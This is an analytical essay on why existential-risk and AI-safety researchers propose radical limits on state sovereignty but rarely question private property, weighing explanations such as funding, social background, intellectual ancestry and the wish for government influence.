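Researchers who fear that AI could leave a small group permanently in charge have an obvious reason to ask who should own it. Schuster and Woods think people in the field hardly ever ask such questions, but their evidence is mostly their own reading. *Endgame Philosophy* is largely about Bostrom, with shorter passages on Toby Ord and Émile Torres, and three authors can't show what hundreds of researchers propose. Schuster and Woods did search publication databases, but they didn't count political proposals. In March 2020 they found 7,166 papers on genocide in Scopus and 100 on human extinction, which supports their complaint that the field ignores a large body of relevant scholarship.

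### How far the claim holds

Nobody else seems to have counted them either. Surveys of researchers have mostly been about other things. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, for example, reports on a survey sent to 135 people at leading organisations in August 2020, which received 75 replies. The survey was about which kinds of AI disaster the researchers thought most likely, and they disagreed considerably. It was not meant to find out what they thought about property or world government.

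*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the closest thing to a content analysis. It compares one text from each of three camps in the AI debate: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. MIRI describes the potential victims as humanity in general and wants a coordinated international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, whereas DAIR wants to redistribute power and resources to marginalised communities. One text can't represent a whole field, and MIRI's views are more drastic than most. Still, the comparison suggests a more exact version of the charge, that researchers will consider radical limits on states but pay much less attention to how wealth and power are divided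 among people.

Bostrom's case for preventive force and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for an enforced halt to AI both fit that version. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) rejects voluntary commitments by AI companies as insufficient and calls for a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. People who distrust *any* form of radical political change would not propose these things, so Schuster and Woods are wrong about sovereignty.

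They are mostly right about property, with some exceptions. Miotti also wants a Multinational AGI Consortium, an internationally governed institution that would research advanced AI itself. If the consortium were exempt from the cap, the most powerful systems would pass from private companies to an international body, much as uranium would have done under the American plan of 1946. Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that direct public control of general-purpose AI might eventually be necessary. Kemp would cap personal wealth. So some researchers are willing to take a particular dangerous technology out of private hands. They much more rarely argue that private ownership of the economy is itself a source of existential risk, or that workers and colonised peoples have different interests in the matter from the laboratories' owners.

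Schuster and Woods also complain that the field takes little interest in small-scale fixes, such as protecting water supplies or persuading institutions to sell their shares in oil and coal. If researchers simply preferred small steps to large ones, they would presumably have taken up some of these fixes.

### Five candidates

A good explanation has to account for why existential risk researchers are bold about sovereignty but cautious about property. They give reasons for preferring reform, and may simply believe them. Critics and sympathisers have suggested at least five other influences.

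| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it were true |
|---|---|
| Method: researchers rank causes by the good that extra money or effort would do | Equal caution about property and sovereignty, since both changes are hard to measure |
| Money: a few technology fortunes pay for the work | More criticism of property from researchers with other sources of income, and changes in the agenda when donors change |
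| Membership: researchers come from a narrow social group | Proposals that match the politics of that group |
| Ancestry: the field inherited its questions from older movements | The same pattern in the earliest texts |
| Access: researchers want governments to listen | Bolder proposals in private than in public, and from people who have given up on officials |

### Method and the systemic change debate

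In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that effective altruists' method of ranking causes cannot evaluate revolution. In "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", her *London Review of Books* review of William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, she pointed out that calculating the value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would require estimating the value of a world unlike any we know and the probability of reaching it. Since nobody can do this convincingly, effective altruists help individuals do more good within the existing order rather than trying to change it.

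Philosophers have since disagreed about whether the fault lies in the method or in how people use it. Brian Berkey (2018) defends the method, arguing that effective altruism does not rule out institutional change, and that effective altruists would have to support a campaign against capitalism if they had good evidence that it would do the most good. Critics might reply that institutional change should come first even when it does less good, but Berkey finds this implausible because it would mean helping people less than one could.

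Antonin Broi (2019) examined more closely the different meanings of "systemic change", which Karnofsky also noticed. The differences matter because Open Philanthropy has funded campaigns on prison reform and house building, so the charge of neglect is much more plausible for the largest changes. Joshua Kissel (2017) tried to reconcile the two sides. He thinks anti-capitalists also need to make the best use of limited effort, and that effective altruists will achieve less than they could if they overlook how capitalism restricts the good anyone can do. Timothy Syme (2019) is more critical, and defends socialists against the suspicion that their proposals are hopelessly vague and that talk of revolution is an excuse for comfortable people to keep their money.

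The two sides can use the same method to value joining a movement and still talk past each other, because they hold different beliefs about what other people will do. Suppose a movement would produce a benefit worth $1 trillion if at least a million people joined, and nothing if fewer did. Someone who is sure that at most 500,000 others will join should value her own membership at zero. If everyone makes the same estimate, nobody will join and the estimate will prove correct. But if she thinks the number of others is equally likely to be anything from zero to two million, she has about a 1 in 2 million chance of being the member who brings the total to a million, so joining is worth about $500,000. Good evidence about what other people will do may not exist until somebody tries to organise them.

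Berkey is therefore right that the method allows for revolution, and Srinivasan is right that people who use it will seldom endorse one. But the method does not explain the field's political preferences very well. Existential risk researchers spend careers studying events that have never happened, such as a machine disempowering humanity, and readily assign them probabilities. A world authority is also no easier to evaluate than common ownership, so if a lack of evidence had ruled out one, it should have ruled out the other.

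### A few large fortunes

Much of the field's money comes from very few people. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in his annual letter of March 2026 that it had directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, so the couple still supplied roughly four fifths. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that in the early years the staff had mostly helped her and Moskovitz give away their money, but that she had always hoped they would serve other donors too.

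Coefficient Giving provided an estimated $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025, though the total includes some double counting. Its share could fall to a little over half in 2026 because other funders expect to give much more. Some of the new money comes from within the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million.

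Donors can shape a field without dictating its views, because they fund the ideas they find convincing and people with other ideas find work elsewhere. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, philanthropic work on extreme AI risks is unusually focused on technical problems, such as explaining what an AI system is doing, rather than social ones. Funding research on that problem requires no change in who owns property.

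The cruder suspicion, that rich people fund research to protect their businesses, fits the facts less well. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, wants his money to support certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Some of these measures could cost AI investors a great deal, but the investors would keep their shares. Tallinn's giving is therefore compatible with a milder suspicion, that donors will accept limits on an industry more readily than limits on wealth.

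The dates are a bigger problem for the funding explanation. Bostrom left property out of his 2002 paper about a decade before Moskovitz and Tuna became major philanthropists, and before there was much of a field to fund. The 2017 report *Existential Risk* also made modest recommendations, although the Finnish foreign ministry paid for it, not a technology billionaire. Money can't have started the pattern, but it may have helped to preserve it if people who would have asked different questions never got a grant.

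### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

The best-known evidence that donors inhibit criticism is what happened to *Democratising Risk*. In a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that this was the 28th version and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, warned that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some of them also tried to prevent publication. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, but did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

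Several funders replied to the post. MacAskill said he was sorry about what they had gone through and offered to fund similar criticism. Another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against them or their institutions. A third wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. In 2022, effective altruists held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement.

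Other readers thought reviewers had objected because the paper was weak. One of the most popular replies complained that it covered too many subjects and ignored obvious counterarguments, including the difficulty of giving future generations a say in a democracy. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant only to list open questions, and that reviewers had demanded far more proof from their paper than from papers with orthodox conclusions. A later commenter noted that Torres, who was already publicly attacking prominent longtermists, was originally a co-author. That might explain some of the hostility.

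Both sides could be telling the truth. Researchers may have kept quiet because they expected punishment that the funders never intended. One anonymous commenter wrote that open disagreement would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant in effective altruism. Self-censorship is hard to measure because people who do it don't publish what they would have said. But the attempt to stop this paper failed, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later included it in an anthology.

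The episode is only indirect evidence about property, because the paper called for democratic control, not an end to capitalism. Cremer and Kemp's post was more radical, proposing to break up the big funders and give people lower down some control over grants. Cremer later said that MacAskill and his team had shown no interest in pursuing her proposals. Researchers who expected trouble for advocating democracy might expect more for advocating socialism, but nobody has tested this.

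### Well educated and left of centre

Researchers may also avoid radical change because they belong to a class that benefits from the present system. Data on effective altruists, who overlap with the field but are not the same group, give this some support. In a 2024 survey, about 30 per cent of those who named their university had attended one of the 25 highest ranked in the world. Three quarters of respondents were white and more than two thirds were men. In an earlier survey, relatively few respondents reported financial or employment instability in childhood.

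In the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 70 per cent of those who described their politics placed themselves on the left or centre left. Another 12 per cent chose the centre, 7 per cent called themselves libertarian and under 5 per cent leaned right. The movement is therefore not conservative, but someone can vote for higher taxes on the rich and still expect a revolution to end badly. The field's proposals are roughly what one would expect from a centre-left graduate of a famous university with some faith in experts and international institutions. That description also fits many civil servants and economists, so these traits may be typical of educated professionals rather than specific to existential risk researchers. A fair test would compare these researchers with other graduates of the same universities.

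The survey organisers could also follow some people from 2022 to 2024. Of 228 who had called themselves left in 2022, 61 had moved to the centre left. Only 7 of 292 on the centre left had moved the other way. People on the left were barely more likely than centrists to drop out of the data (77 and 74 per cent). So there is little evidence that the movement drives its left wing away, and some that those who stay become more moderate. They may simply be getting older or following a wider political trend. The share on the left was also unusually high in 2022, so part of the decline could be chance.

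### Transhumanists and nuclear strategists

The pattern is already visible in Bostrom's early work. He came to the subject through transhumanism, and in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Before that, he took part in the mailing list of the Extropians, a California group whose members discussed superintelligence, nanotechnology and defeating ageing. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were also on the list. Many Extropians were libertarians, and the group's principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that unplanned arrangements such as markets often work better than central direction.

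Cremer and Kemp find that the field's dominant approach closely resembles the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 term for Silicon Valley's mixture of technological determinism and free-market economics. This ideology's influence would help explain why, as Schuster and Woods observe, changing human nature seems easier to imagine than ending capitalism. Some of that influence remains on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, where 25 per cent of respondents to a 2023 survey were libertarians, more than three times the share among effective altruists.

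But transhumanism also has socialist origins. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, British scientists who speculated in the 1920s about redesigning human beings, both became Communists. H. G. Wells wrote about human extinction long before he called for a collectivised world. If existential risk researchers had inherited libertarian politics, we would also expect them to have a different attitude to sovereignty, since libertarians such as Caplan usually fear world government more than anyone else does.

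Cold War strategy better explains the interest in sovereignty. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, listed possible wars that would kill between 2 million and 160 million Americans. He estimated that the economy would take between one and 100 years to recover. Bostrom made a similar comparison on a larger scale when he separated endurable disasters from terminal ones. Strategists like Kahn mostly treated states as the players and looked for ways to change their incentives, and who owned the factories mattered little to this work.

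Researchers still draw on that tradition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is a systematic review of work that takes lessons for AI from nuclear history. It groups this work under four headings, none of which is ownership: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The review covers only work that makes the nuclear comparison, so it can't show how much the comparison influences the whole field. Nuclear history also includes a 1946 plan, drawn up by consultants, for an international body to own dangerous atomic plants. Anyone who learned from the Cold War could have learned from this plan too, and some researchers have studied it in detail.

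The field's intellectual origins explain the timing better than its funding does, and the two traditions together nearly explain both halves of the pattern. But inherited habits should weaken as people arrive from other disciplines, so something else must be sustaining this one.

### Being heard by governments

The wish for official influence could lead existential risk researchers to avoid radical political change. Cremer and Kemp describe scholars in the field as "rapidly and intentionally growing in influence". They note that the UN Secretary-General has referred to existential risks in a major report, that Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, passes researchers' advice to the government. A researcher who wants a minister to fund disease surveillance has good reason not to start by proposing to abolish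 private property. Schuster and Woods observe that Bostrom's lists of risks read like a high-level government briefing. They consider this bad philosophy because a list leaves many assumptions undefended, but it may be an effective way to reach busy officials.

Two of Bostrom's publications count against the idea that researchers avoid radical political change merely out of tact. He published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and then wrote in a popular essay that fundamental changes in policing or global governance might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. He was hardly trying to sound moderate, though a proposal for more policing may offend officials less than one for reducing private wealth.

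MIRI is the more useful case because it had little left to lose by being radical. In 2024 it announced that it was prioritising policy and public communication, having largely lost hope that technical research would succeed in time, and few governments want to hear its demand for a halt. It became radical about sovereignty but did not take up common ownership. MIRI is only one organisation, but its silence about property looks more like a real difference of opinion than diplomacy.

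### Explaining a belief and refuting it

A researcher may reject common ownership because a billionaire pays her salary and still be right. The cause of her belief matters mainly to outsiders deciding how much weight to give her opinion. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that common ownership would reduce existential risk. Researchers would reject it 90 per cent of the time if it would not help, and 30 per cent of the time if it would. When the outsider learns that they reject it, she should become 75 per cent confident that it would not help. But if their funding or training would lead them to reject it 90 per cent of the time either way, she should stay at 50. A discreditable explanation of this kind means the researchers' agreement is not evidence against common ownership, but it gives no reason to think common ownership would help.

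The same applies to their critics. Schuster and Woods work in literary studies, where hostility to capitalism is common and seldom harms a career. That might explain their view, but readers still have to judge their argument about growth and the outsourcing of risk on its merits.

An anonymous survey could provide better evidence about the causes without much difficulty. It could ask researchers separate questions about ownership and sovereignty, and ask who pays them. If researchers with university or government salaries were no more critical of property than those who depend on technology fortunes, funding would look like a weak explanation. If anonymous answers were much more radical than published work, fear of donors or the wish for access would look like a stronger one.

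Changes in funding offer another test. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX became one of the field's largest sources of money in 2022 and collapsed that November. Someone could compare what its grantees proposed before and after they found new support, although many moved to other technology donors. To test the method explanation, existential risk researchers could rate two imaginary policies with the same cost, chance of success and effect on risk, one transferring companies to public ownership and the other setting up an international inspectorate. People who cared only about cost-effectiveness would rate the two equally, so a strong preference for the inspectorate would point to politics or training. The 2020 survey got its 75 replies with an online questionnaire, so most of this research would need little money.
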